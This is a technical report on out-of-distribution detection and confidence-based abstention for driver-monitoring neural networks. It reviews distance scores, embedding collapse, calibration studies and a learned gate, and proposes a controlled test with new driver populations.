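Suppose, for example, that the two classes have means (−1.5,0) and (1.5,0), with a variance of 1 in both directions, no correlation and equal numbers of inputs. For a point (a, b), the probability of the favoured class is 1/(1 + exp(−3|a|)). The confidence gate flags points where this probability is below 64%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The distance gate uses the cut-off of 5.99 from the earlier two-dimensional example.

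| Park and colleagues' category | Example point | Squared distance | Confidence | Distance gate | Confidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: near the boundary, near the reference data (faces) | (0,0) | 2.25 | 50% | accepts | flags |
| 2: far from the boundary, far from the reference data (reviews) | (5,0) | 12.25 | above 99.9% | flags | accepts |
| 3: near the boundary, far from the reference data (X-rays) | (0,4) | 18.25 | 50% | flags | flags |

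Park and colleagues leave out inputs that are far from the boundary but overlap with the reference data, because they don't regard these as shifted. This makes sense if the embedding defines the distribution, but it excludes a case that matters for driver monitoring, in which a new group of drivers looks different in the cabin but still has embeddings in the middle of a familiar class. In the example, an embedding at (1.5,0) has a distance of 0 and a confidence of 99%, so both gates accept it. This is harmless if the prediction is right, but neither gate can prevent an unsafe false negative when a drowsy driver's embedding lies among those of alert drivers.

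The categories therefore help explain a result after the test, but a developer can't assign a new population to one of them without recordings of that population. The number of classes may also matter. Both image classifiers had only two, like a simple awake-or-drowsy monitor, while a network that distinguishes 17 activities has many more class boundaries where images of an unfamiliar driver could fall.

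### Changing the training

Because shifted faces ended up between the two classes, Park and colleagues tried to move the classes apart. They added two terms to the usual training objective, which rewards only correct classification. One rewards distance between the class means. The other rewards variation in each number in the embedding and penalizes numbers that duplicate one another.

Adding both terms raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for one-year-olds from 0.51 to 0.90, while the distance term alone raised it only to 0.58 and the variety term alone to 0.56. With both terms, accuracy on 26-year-olds fell only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.1%.

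Their measurements suggest why the distance term is not enough on its own. With that term alone, nearly all the variation in the embeddings collapsed into two directions. The network could separate the classes widely along those directions while discarding other information about the image. Park and colleagues compare this to a classifier that tells apples from bananas by colour alone, and so could not recognise a fire engine as something new. Adding the variety term restored some of the lost variation.

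The improvement was much smaller at driving ages. For 17- and 18-year-olds, the gate flagged 11% of images, up from 5%. Even for one-year-olds, it missed 54% of images on average, and the result varied widely between training runs. A carmaker would also have to retrain the monitor, which isn't possible when a supplier provides it as a closed product.

Park and colleagues also summed Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the ordinary network. For one-year-olds, this raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66, so the earlier layers evidently kept some information about age that was weaker or absent near the output. The next section discusses why training can remove such information.

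*COMBOOD* (2026) likewise describes Mahalanobis distance as effective for inputs far from the training data but unsatisfactory for nearby ones, and combines it with nearest-neighbour distance. The combination could help when shifted embeddings fall into an empty gap between classes, but less when they overlap with the reference data, as most of the face embeddings did.

Other researchers have focused on the length of the embeddings. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (2025) proposes a version of Müller and Hein's scaling with a strength that the developer can tune. Neither version changes an embedding's direction, so a face embedding that points halfway between the male and female classes will still do so after scaling. The foundation-model encoders that Keser and colleagues tested on road images might keep more information about age, since their training was not limited to one narrow task in which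 age could be ignored. A limited search found no repeat of the age experiment with any of these newer methods, so it is unknown whether they would do better.

### A controlled test for drivers

A direct test would change one attribute of the drivers and keep everything else, including the car, as similar as possible. For age, the test could work as follows:

1. Recruit a reference group of drivers aged 25 to 35 and several older groups, one for each decade up to 75. Match the groups for sex, height, skin tone and glasses.
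2. Record everyone in the same car with the same camera, lighting and tasks. Mix the groups across recording days, so that a camera that slowly works loose affects all of them equally.
3. Divide the reference group by person into three parts. Use the first to fit the detector, the second to set its threshold, and keep the third for testing.
4. Fix the threshold at a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%, before scoring any of the test recordings.
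5. Score the third part of the reference group and all the older groups at that threshold.

The third part of the reference group is the control that Köpüklü and colleagues' experiment lacks. If the detector flags 14% of frames from drivers over 65 and 13% of frames from new drivers aged 25 to 35, it's responding almost entirely to unfamiliar individuals, not to age. If it flags only 5% of the younger drivers' frames, it does rate the older group as more unusual. Testing several age groups, like Park and colleagues' series of ages, would also show how large the age difference has to be before the detector responds.

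The comparison can be better controlled for attributes that a person can put on or take off, such as glasses or a face mask. Each driver can make the same recording with and without the item, so both sets of frames show the same people.

The test should include at least one confidence score and one distance score, because Park and colleagues found that each can fail where the other works. It should also run the distance score on both the monitor's own embeddings and a separate encoder's. If the score detects the new group only on the separate encoder's embeddings, the monitor's network has probably discarded the information that distinguishes the group.

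Researchers should report misses by driver as well as by frame. Suppose a test has 40 older drivers with 1,000 frames each, and the detector misses 75% of the 40,000 frames. It might have flagged a quarter of each driver's frames, or every frame from ten drivers and none from the other 30. A rule that flags a driver when the detector has flagged more than 15% of a trip's frames would catch all 40 drivers in the first case but only ten in the second. The other 30 could drive the car for years without being flagged.

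This rule for whole trips needs its own threshold, also set on drivers from the reference group. With 19 such drivers, the developer could set it at the highest share of flagged frames among them. A new driver from the same population would then have at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. With fewer than 19 drivers, this method can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5% per driver, however many frames each driver provides.

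*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) evaluates a detector on 200 simulated driving episodes, counting false alarms by episode and measuring how many frames pass before the detector responds to a change. A test of new drivers could report the same measures, with the delay counted from the start of the trip, since the driver is unfamiliar from the first frame.

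The number of drivers limits what the test can show. If a detector flagged none of six drivers from a new group, the share of that whole group it would flag could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). With 50 drivers and no flags, the upper limit falls to about 6%.

Researchers could measure the monitor's accuracy on the same recordings if they had labels for what each driver was doing or how sleepy the driver was. For each driver, they could then report coverage, accuracy on the accepted frames and the number of unsafe false negatives.

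But researchers can measure the detector's response without those labels. For example, they could already compare how often it flags people in each group in the iCarB recordings, if the recordings include enough people from each group in the same car with the same camera.

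## Why distance scores miss shifts in models trained on one domain

In Park and colleagues' age experiment, a network trained on 26-year-olds gave embeddings in which Mahalanobis distance could not pick out babies. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for failures like this, called domain-sensitivity collapse. When all the training images come from one domain, such as one camera or one style of photograph, the features that mark the domain are the same in every class. These features don't help the network choose between classes, so training tends to remove them from the embedding. An image from another domain can then get an embedding similar to those of the training images.

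Driver-monitoring data seem to come from a single domain, because texting and normal driving are usually recorded in the same cabins by the same camera. But Yang and colleagues tested medical, satellite and other images, not cabin images, so applying their explanation to driver monitors is an inference.

### A feature that training discards

Their simplest case is a linear network. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

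x = y a + s,

where a is the direction that separates the two classes and s is variation that doesn't depend on the label. The network computes an embedding z = Ax and classifies it with weights w. Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on large weights:

average of log(1 + exp(−y wᵀAx)) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²).

Yang and colleagues argue that any part of A, the matrix that maps inputs to embeddings, that responds to directions at right angles to a increases the penalty without reducing the loss. The best A therefore ignores those directions. If a new camera changes the input by δ, at right angles to a, the embedding changes by Aδ = 0, so no score computed from the embedding can detect the new camera.

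The argument also requires that variation along a be unrelated to variation in the other directions. Suppose bright light makes drivers squint. Brightness alone does not indicate drowsiness, but a network could use it to correct its estimate of eye closure, so training would favor keeping it. Real networks may therefore keep some information about the domain.

A two-dimensional example shows why the amount matters. Suppose each cabin image is reduced to two numbers, eye opening and colour tint. On an arbitrary scale, the mean eye opening is 2 for awake drivers and −2 for drowsy drivers, and the mean tint is 0 for both. Within each class, the two numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A new camera adds 10 to the tint, so a typical awake driver appears at (2, 10).

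The table compares networks that keep the tint at full strength, at 1% strength, or not at all. For the last column, the developer added 0.01 to each variance before inverting the covariance matrix, a common precaution when some variances are close to zero.

| Tint kept in the embedding | New embedding | Ordinary distance from the "awake" mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | The same, with 0.01 added |
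|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | (2, 10) | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| 1% | (2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| None | (2, 0) | 0 | no inverse | 0 |

In the second row, a nearest-neighbour gate would probably accept the image, because a shift of 0.1 is small compared with the normal spread in eye opening. Plain Mahalanobis distance still detects the shift, because it divides by the tint's remaining variance, which is only 0.0001. The precaution of adding 0.01 raises that variance to 0.0101, so the squared distance falls well below the 5.99 cut-off and the shift is missed. In the third row, no shift remains to be detected.

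### How far the collapse goes

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the means of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions. Yang and colleagues measure how many directions an embedding really uses by its effective rank. If v_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction,

effective rank = exp(−the sum of v_i log v_i).

The effective rank equals k when the variance is spread equally over k directions. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048-number embeddings, on eight image collections. The effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes in six of them. For slides of colon tissue with six classes, it was 5.2. If the embeddings of an awake-or-drowsy monitor collapsed this far, they would vary in only one or two directions.

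The paper also derives a bound for nearest-neighbour distance. Let ε be the difference between ordinary and shifted embeddings within the main class directions, and let τ² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the embedding components outside those directions, for both kinds of input. The stated bound on the average gap between the two score distributions (their Wasserstein distance) is ε + 4τ². If both terms are small, shifted inputs get nearly the same scores as ordinary ones. The proof appears to support a term proportional to τ instead of τ², which gives a weaker bound when τ is small, but the gap still shrinks to zero as ε and τ do.

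A shift can still be detectable when the gap is small, because collapse also reduces the spread of the ordinary embeddings. If awake drivers' embeddings differed from one another by only 0.001, a shift of 0.1 would be easy to detect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the gap is tiny.

Yang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that some signal often survives. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six collapsed collections, images from other domains had more of their embedding outside the class directions than ordinary images did.

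### Training with a teacher

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a general-purpose encoder (a frozen DINOv2) to make the smaller network keep more information:

1. Compute the teacher's embedding of each training image, and the mean for each class.
2. Subtract the overall mean and remove the directions in which the class means differ. The remainder describes how images vary within a class.
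3. Add a small extra output to the network being trained, and reward it for predicting the direction of this remainder. The loss is the usual classification loss plus 1 minus the cosine between prediction and target.
4. After training, discard the teacher and the extra output. The finished network runs as fast as before.

The method needs no unusual images, but the network can learn only about variation in the training images. Recordings from one cabin would show how drivers differ but not how cabins differ.

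Yang and colleagues tested the networks on images from outside each domain, including handwritten digits, textures, everyday objects and chest X-rays. They set the threshold to catch 95% of these images and measured the false-alarm rate on images from within the domain. They call this rate FPR@95, but it differs from the FPR95 used so far in this report, which fixes the false-alarm rate and measures the share of outside images missed.

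| Training images | Classes | Effective rank, ordinary → guided | False alarms with Mahalanobis, ordinary → guided | False alarms with nearest neighbours, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5 → 12 | 13% → 1% | 13% → 2% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5 → 10 | 4% → 1% | 32% → 18% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8 → 16 | 14% → 2% | 31% → 5% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6 → 18 | 6% → 3% | 15% → 8% |
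| Food | 67 | 65 → 117 | 52% → 35% | 63% → 51% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 5 → 47 | 30% → 32% | 34% → 28% |
| Waste | 6 | 79 → 65 | 14% → 18% | 32% → 29% |
| Rocks | 5 | 308 → 389 | 47% → 34% | 60% → 40% |

Before guided training, the Mahalanobis detector on the food network had to reject half of all ordinary food photographs to catch 95% of unrelated images such as digits and X-rays. Guided training with the teacher lowered the average false-alarm rate for nearest neighbours from 35% to 23%. For Mahalanobis distance, Yang and colleagues report a drop from 26% to 14% in their summary, but their results by collection average 22% before and 16% after, so the actual drop may be smaller.

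Classification accuracy rose on five collections, by up to 7.7 percentage points, but fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. The method also made some confidence-based gates worse. On clothing, for example, the maximum-probability gate's false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 54%.

These results support the remedy more than the explanation. Mahalanobis distance did far worse on rocks, which showed only mild collapse, than on the heavily collapsed kidney images. For yoga poses, the effective rank rose tenfold, but Mahalanobis false alarms did not fall. Other factors clearly matter. The rock collection, for instance, has only 1,245 training images, fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of the covariance matrix. A carmaker could easily measure the effective rank of its own monitor's embeddings, but the value wouldn't show whether a gate works.

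Collapse may even help some detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that scores based on class centres and decision boundaries become more competitive as embeddings collapse. However, they trained their networks on varied photographs of everyday objects, where the domain and the class are harder to separate, and ranked detectors by how well they caught wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

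They also used eight measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network, without using any unusual images. The best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single detector used everywhere. This partly addresses how to choose a score before the shift is known, but the developer would still not know which detector on the shortlist is best.

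### Artefacts that resemble what the model relies on

A distance score may give little weight to a change even when the embedding may contain plenty of information about it. Anthony and colleagues' Mahalanobis gate detected red ink on skin photographs better than black ink, and they found the same pattern in many other detectors. Detection was usually better when an artefact resembled the part of the image that the model relies on, which in their case was a reddish lesion. They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

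Their clearest test of the cause used chest X-rays. The researchers trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, then added a square covering 1% of each test image. When they changed the square from very bright to very dark, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell by 6.3% on average. They then trained new networks on images in which the hearts had been darkened, and AUROC instead fell by 4.3% when the square went from dark to bright. Since the squares were the same in both cases, the reversal must come from what the networks had learned.

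Researchers compared 40 detectors on skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts. AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower for confidence-based ones, when the marks or charts differed in colour from the lesion than when they were similar. Most detectors also did worse when the researchers digitally recoloured the charts to look unlike the lesions, so other differences between the photographs don't explain the effect.

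On factory photographs, the drop ranged from almost nothing to a complete failure:

| Detector | Pills, similar ink | Pills, dissimilar ink | Metal nuts, similar ink | Metal nuts, dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Maximum probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

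These figures rest on only 18 pills and 16 nuts with ink on them, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that the artefact's colour moves the embedding mainly along directions in which ordinary images already vary a lot. In the skin network, a direction's variance and its sensitivity to ink colour had a rank correlation of 0.47. Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so it gives less weight to movement in those directions. In the tint example, by contrast, the change remained only in a direction with very little variance. Variance also can't be the whole explanation, because nearest-neighbour distance doesn't divide by it and had the largest drop in the table.

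The poorly detected marks were not harmless. Purple ink reduced the skin network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

Randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation during training was an unreliable fix. With strong changes, the gap between similar and dissimilar ink narrowed from about 16 points to 10 for nearest neighbours, but it widened from 6 to 10 for another feature-based detector, and the network's accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the embedding narrowed the gap more consistently. The researchers found these directions using colour charts, and removing them also narrowed the gap for ink, but finding them required examples of artefacts in both similar and dissimilar colours.

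The experiments varied colour and brightness but not position, so they don't show whether a drowsiness monitor's gate would detect strange glasses but miss a strange hat. It might, because the monitor relies heavily on the eyes.

### Unusual events in a new scene

Retraining a network or removing directions from its embedding might not help if the reference images all show one place. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested distance scores on surveillance video from four public collections. Each collection's training part shows only normal activity, such as people walking, while its test part also contains unusual events, such as bicycles on a footpath or someone running. Four frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, turned whole frames into embeddings. Each frame's score was its distance to reference frames from either the same collection or a different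 one.

For three of the collections, Rashidi compared two scores, averaging AUROC over the four encoders:

| Score | Reference frames from the same collection | Reference frames from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| Mahalanobis, with a single mean | 0.704 | 0.497 |

On average, none of the distances Rashidi used separated unusual frames from normal ones better than chance in a new scene, so resetting the threshold wouldn't help. But the nearest-neighbour figure for a new scene ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 across all four collections and four encoders, and it often depended on which scene supplied the reference frames.

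The nearest-neighbour gate raised many false alarms even in the familiar scene. At a threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames, it raised a median of about 26,000 false alarms an hour there and 32,000 in a new scene. An hour of normal video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the gate flagged 73% of normal frames in the familiar scene and 90% in the new one. A gate that flagged 90% of frames at random would perform as well as this one did in the new scene.

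The test measures how well the detector separates events from other frames within the new scene, not whether it detects the change of scene. If all frames from a new camera lay far from the reference frames, the detector could flag every one as new and still have an AUROC of 0.5 for events. In a car, a gate based on such a detector would reject nearly every frame from a new cabin. If the carmaker raised the threshold until most frames passed, the gate would not separate ordinary frames from unusual ones.

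### When a score runs backwards

When AUROC is below 0.5, the score usually ranks shifted inputs as more ordinary than familiar ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) reports a severe case of this in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

A study trained one network to tell normal from abnormal recordings and another to diagnose dementia, using two hospital collections with more than 1,000 people each. It then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets or applying the wrong filter. Each altered recording was paired with the original from the same person, so only the signal differed.

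The table gives AUROC for one strong version of each change. The four confidence scores include maximum probability and ODIN. SITN ("Signal in the Noise") uses a separate model, trained without labels, to convert each recording into what should look like random noise. It flags the recording if the result doesn't look like noise.

| Change to the recording | Mahalanobis, normality network | Mahalanobis, dementia network | Best of four confidence scores, normality network | SITN, normality data |
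|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

Mahalanobis distance did better than all four confidence scores on the first three changes to the normality data, but it did much worse than chance when a filter removed the slow activity, and worse still when that filter was stronger. Bomatter and Gouk don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the filtered signal is weaker and activates the network less, which would move its embedding towards the centre of the reference data, much as Müller and Hein found with plain black images.

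If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the dementia network's AUROC of 0.153 means that the filtered recordings score 1.45 lower on average than the ordinary ones. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary recordings, the gate would flag about 0.1% of the filtered ones. The filtering would therefore make the gate abstain less often, and someone watching the overall flag rate would think that the data had become more ordinary.

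Reversing the score, so that larger values count as more ordinary, would improve detection in this case but worsen it in the others. The AUROC for a changed reference electrode, for example, would fall from 0.93 to 0.07. It would be better to flag scores that are either unusually low or unusually high. In the example, flagging the lowest and highest 2.5% of ordinary scores would catch about 30% of the filtered recordings. Bomatter and Gouk tested a similar two-sided rule on another score, the likelihood of a recording under a generative model. AUROC rose from 0.02 to 0.98 when activity above 15 Hz was removed, but only from 0.37 to 0.55 when activity below 8 Hz was removed.

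SITN's success is consistent with the idea that training on class labels discards useful information. It doesn't prove this, because the model SITN uses also has a different architecture and was trained for 20 times as many steps.

Two smaller tests in the study concern people instead of equipment. In the first, the researchers trained detectors on one person's recordings and tested them on that person and eight others. Only SITN clearly separated the familiar person from the rest. In the second, they fitted detectors to the dementia collection, in which only 14 of 950 training participants were under 50, and scored people in the other collection. No method, including SITN, gave younger people clearly higher scores. A detector can apparently detect an unfamiliar person but miss an unfamiliar age group.

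### Does a general-purpose encoder avoid the problem?

If training on one domain discards information about other domains, one remedy is to fit the gate to an encoder that never had such training. Keser and colleagues' road gates, which used foundation models, suggest that this can work, and Yang and colleagues' results support it more directly. With the frozen DINOv2 teacher as encoder, Mahalanobis distance caught 95% of images from other domains at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. After they fine-tuned DINOv2 on each collection's own classes, the false-alarm rate rose to about 22%. A carmaker that trains a general-purpose encoder to recognise driver activities could therefore lose most of the benefit.

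The frozen DINOv2 encoder did badly on a different test, in which the unusual images came from the same domain but showed classes left out of training. To catch 95% of these, it had to flag 81% of ordinary images, compared with about 70% for a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way. On colon tissue, it had to flag 100% of ordinary images. DINOv2 easily distinguishes a tissue slide from a chest X-ray, but its embeddings did not make one type of colon tissue stand out from the others.

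Rashidi's encoders were also frozen and off the shelf, but they still failed in new scenes. Of the four, DINOv2 had the highest average AUROC in familiar scenes (0.725) and the lowest in new ones (0.490). The encoders differed little in new scenes, so this is weak evidence that better encoders transfer worse, but it does show that a general-purpose encoder is not enough by itself.

These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. An encoder that records a scene in detail makes a new scene easy to notice, but it may also place every frame from that scene so far from the reference frames that a bicycle adds little to the distance. For driver monitoring, a frozen encoder looks more promising for noticing a new camera or cabin than for finding a new activity in a familiar cabin.

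A change in the driver population doesn't fit neatly into either category. The camera, cabin and activities can stay the same while the faces change, and two groups of faces may differ more like two types of colon tissue than like a slide and an X-ray. An encoder may also record faces in so much detail that every new driver looks unusual, regardless of group. Only a controlled test on drivers could distinguish these possibilities.

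## Confidence scores and learned gates that let a driver monitor abstain

A driver monitor can abstain when no single activity has a much higher predicted probability than the others. This takes almost no extra computation and, unlike an embedding-distance gate, doesn't require stored embeddings of reference data to compare with each input. But it works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong, and in tests on driver videos, some networks were nearly certain of wrong answers. A newer approach is to train a small second model, called a gate, to predict when the monitor's answer is reliable.

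### Confidence, entropy and margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits s_1 to s_C into positive numbers that add up to 1:

q_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_C)).

An abstention rule can use these numbers in several ways:

- **Confidence** is the largest q_c, the maximum softmax probability that Park and colleagues tested. The system abstains when it is too low.
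- **Entropy** is the score used earlier with Monte Carlo dropout, here without the division by log C. The system abstains when it is too high.
- **Margin** is the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. The system abstains when it is too small.

The rules can disagree. Suppose a monitor distinguishes six activities. In frame A, it assigns 0.50 to texting, 0.49 to drinking and 0.01 to yawning. In frame B, it assigns 0.50 to texting and 0.10 to each of the other five.

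| | Confidence | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Frame B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.61 |

A margin rule would reject frame A first, an entropy rule would reject frame B first, and a confidence rule treats them alike.

With only two classes, such as awake and drowsy, the rules reject the same inputs if each is set to reject the same share. If m is the margin, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so a larger margin always means higher confidence and lower entropy.

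None of the rules uses the meaning of the classes. If a monitor assigns a probability of 0.49 to texting with the left hand, 0.49 to texting with the right hand and 0.02 to normal driving, its confidence is 0.49. Ahsani and Khalaj's monitor, which requires 0.75 for a single behaviour, would give no alert, although the network puts the probability of texting at 98%. Adding the probabilities of all the unsafe activities would avoid this.

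### Overconfidence on Drive&Act

In *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), Roitberg, Peng and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on Drive&Act. They trained two video networks, I3D and P3D, to recognise 34 activities. According to *TransDARC* (2022), no person appears in more than one data split, so the test results are for people who were not in the training data.

Their main measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the clips into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

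ECE = the sum over all bins of (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n clips fall in bin b. If a network is 98% confident on average in one bin but only 80% of those clips are correct, the bin's gap is 18 points.

On the test drivers, I3D had an expected calibration error of 16%, and 43% for the rarer half of the activities. The network was much too confident in both cases. Roitberg, Haurilet and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-sensitive Activity Recognition*, also found errors above 20% on a collection of general action videos, so the problem isn't specific to vehicle cabins.

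Overconfidence usually comes from the training objective, which treats each training clip's label as 100% correct. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training clips correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by raising its confidence towards 1.

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number τ before the softmax. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give 98% confidence, which falls to 82% with τ = 2. The predicted class stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. Developers choose τ using validation data. Roitberg and colleagues' own method, CARING, uses a small network to calculate a separate τ for each clip from the classifier's internal features. This τ is never below 1, so CARING can reduce confidence but not raise it.

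| Confidence from I3D | Calibration error, validation drivers | Test drivers | Test drivers, rarer activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 11.7% | 16.0% | 43.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 6.6% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| CARING | 3.0% | 6.0% | 23.6% |

CARING did better on the validation clips partly because it learned from them. But the unadjusted network also had a larger error on the test drivers, so some of the difference probably comes from the drivers or their clips.

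Both repairs left the confidence for some activities badly wrong. I3D never recognised "opening backpack", yet its average confidence on those clips was 98.8%. CARING reduced this to 82.7%, so a gate with a 75% threshold would probably still accept most of the wrong answers. Drive&Act has only 27 clips of this activity, so these figures are uncertain. On the 688 clips of "placing an object", the network was right 67% of the time, but its average confidence was 93%.

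Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a good gate. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so a gate that rejects the least confident 10% rejects the same inputs before and after scaling. Scaling matters when the threshold is a fixed probability such as 0.75. CARING can change the order because τ varies by clip, but Roitberg and colleagues did not measure how many errors a gate would catch at a given coverage. I3D and P3D are older networks, so these figures don't describe the monitors in cars in 2026.

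### Activities absent from training

A network labels every image with one of the activities it was trained on, even if the image shows a new activity, and its confidence can be higher than for a familiar one. Suppose a familiar image gives three activities logits of 2, 1 and 0, so the network's confidence in the first is 67%. If an unfamiliar image activates the network twice as strongly in the same direction, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 87%.

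*Informed Democracy* (2018) describes an early attempt to detect new activities in general action videos. The method estimates each classifier's uncertainty and has the classifiers vote on whether an activity is new, rather than relying on the top probability. Researchers have since adapted the idea to Drive&Act by withholding some activities from training.

Köpüklü and colleagues' gate flags whatever doesn't resemble normal driving. It missed new distracting actions only slightly more often than familiar ones. According to TUM's *Driver Anomaly Detection (DAD) Dataset*, they recorded their own data because no public driver dataset suited this test. Their gate doesn't use softmax confidence, so a confidence threshold might not do as well.

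A warning system may not need to identify a new activity. It can warn a driver who is peeling an orange without having a class for that activity. But a novelty score is not enough for a monitor that must tell dangerous new activities from harmless ones, such as scratching an ear.

### A gate that learns when to abstain

In *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a gate for a monitor that estimates whether driving places low or high demand on the driver. They used manD, a dataset of assisted driving with video and body signals. The labels depend heavily on the driving scenario, and Qiu and colleagues don't present them as a medical measure of stress or workload.

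The monitor has two models:

- The fast model, or "student", takes a short colour video of the driver and a window of heart-rate and skin-conductance readings. It computes features from each, joins them, and outputs a probability of low and of high demand. It takes about 3 milliseconds per window.
- The slow model is a large vision-language model, which can interpret images and text. It takes 8.6 seconds per window, so the system can use it only occasionally.

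The gate estimates ρ, the probability that the student's label is correct. Its inputs are the student's confidence, entropy and margin, the quality of the body signals, and any disagreement between the student and a version that uses only video. It can also use predictions of the driver's future state.

If ρ is at or above a threshold τ, the system accepts the student's label. Otherwise, it can abstain and trigger a safety intervention, replace the student's label with the slow model's, or accept the student's label only if the two models agree.

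Qiu and colleagues chose the threshold and fallback using a utility function that gives each outcome a value:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts a correct label | +R_cor |
| Accepts "low" when demand is high (unsafe false negative) | −C_ufn |
| Accepts "high" when demand is low | −C_err |
| Abstains | −C_abs |
| Takes time ℓ to respond | −C_lat × ℓ, in addition to the above |

C_ufn is larger than C_err, but the paper gives no values for either. The researchers first trained the gate to predict whether the student would be correct, giving serious errors more weight. They then tried combinations of thresholds and fallbacks on separate calibration data, chose the pair with the highest average utility, and kept it fixed for the test.

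The costs imply a stricter standard for accepting "low" than "high". Ignoring time, accepting "low" is worth ρR_cor − (1 − ρ)C_ufn on average, while abstaining is worth −C_abs. Accepting is better when

ρ > (C_ufn − C_abs) / (R_cor + C_ufn).

Suppose R_cor and C_err are 1, C_abs is 0.5 and C_ufn is 5. The system should then accept "low" only if it is at least 75% likely to be correct. For "high", C_err replaces C_ufn in the formula, so the threshold falls to 25%.

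### Which predictions the gate rejected

The table compares the gate with simpler rules at the same coverage. The last column shows the share of all high-demand windows that the system accepted as low-demand.

| Rule | Coverage | Unsafe false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 17.4% |
| Abstain at random | 84% | 14.7% |
| Abstain at low confidence, high entropy or small margin | 84% | 10.3% |
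| Learned gate | 84% | 5.3% |

Confidence, entropy and margin share one row because they have to give the same result with two classes.

The gate did much better than a confidence threshold, but much of its advantage came from rejecting "low" labels. The coverage, error rates and F1 that Qiu and colleagues report for one of their four training runs are enough to calculate what it rejected:

| True demand | Student's label | Windows | Accepted | Abstained |
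|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 658 | 200 | 458 |
| High | High | 3,130 | 3,111 | 19 |
| Low | Low | 463 | 276 | 187 |
| Low | High | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The gate rejected 645 of the 1,121 "low" labels and 19 of the 3,133 "high" labels. This makes sense because 59% of the student's "low" labels were wrong, while almost all of its "high" labels were right.

A much simpler rule, abstaining on 664 randomly chosen "low" labels, could exploit the same pattern. It would have the same coverage as the gate and leave about 268 unsafe false negatives, or 7.1%, compared with 10.3% for a confidence threshold. About two-thirds of the gate's advantage over the confidence threshold could therefore come from abstaining on "low" labels, regardless of which ones. Qiu and colleagues tested neither this rule nor a confidence threshold applied only to "low" labels.

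### The gain depends on the fallback

When a system abstains on a high-demand window, it avoids an unsafe false negative, but it still hasn't recognised the high demand. Qiu and colleagues add the two outcomes together and call the total "unhandled positives". This total rose slightly, from 17.4% when the system accepted everything to 18.0% with the gate:

| | Accept everything | Learned gate, average of four runs |
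|---|---|---|
| High demand accepted as low | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| High demand, system abstained | 0% | 12.7% |
| Total | 17.4% | 18.0% |

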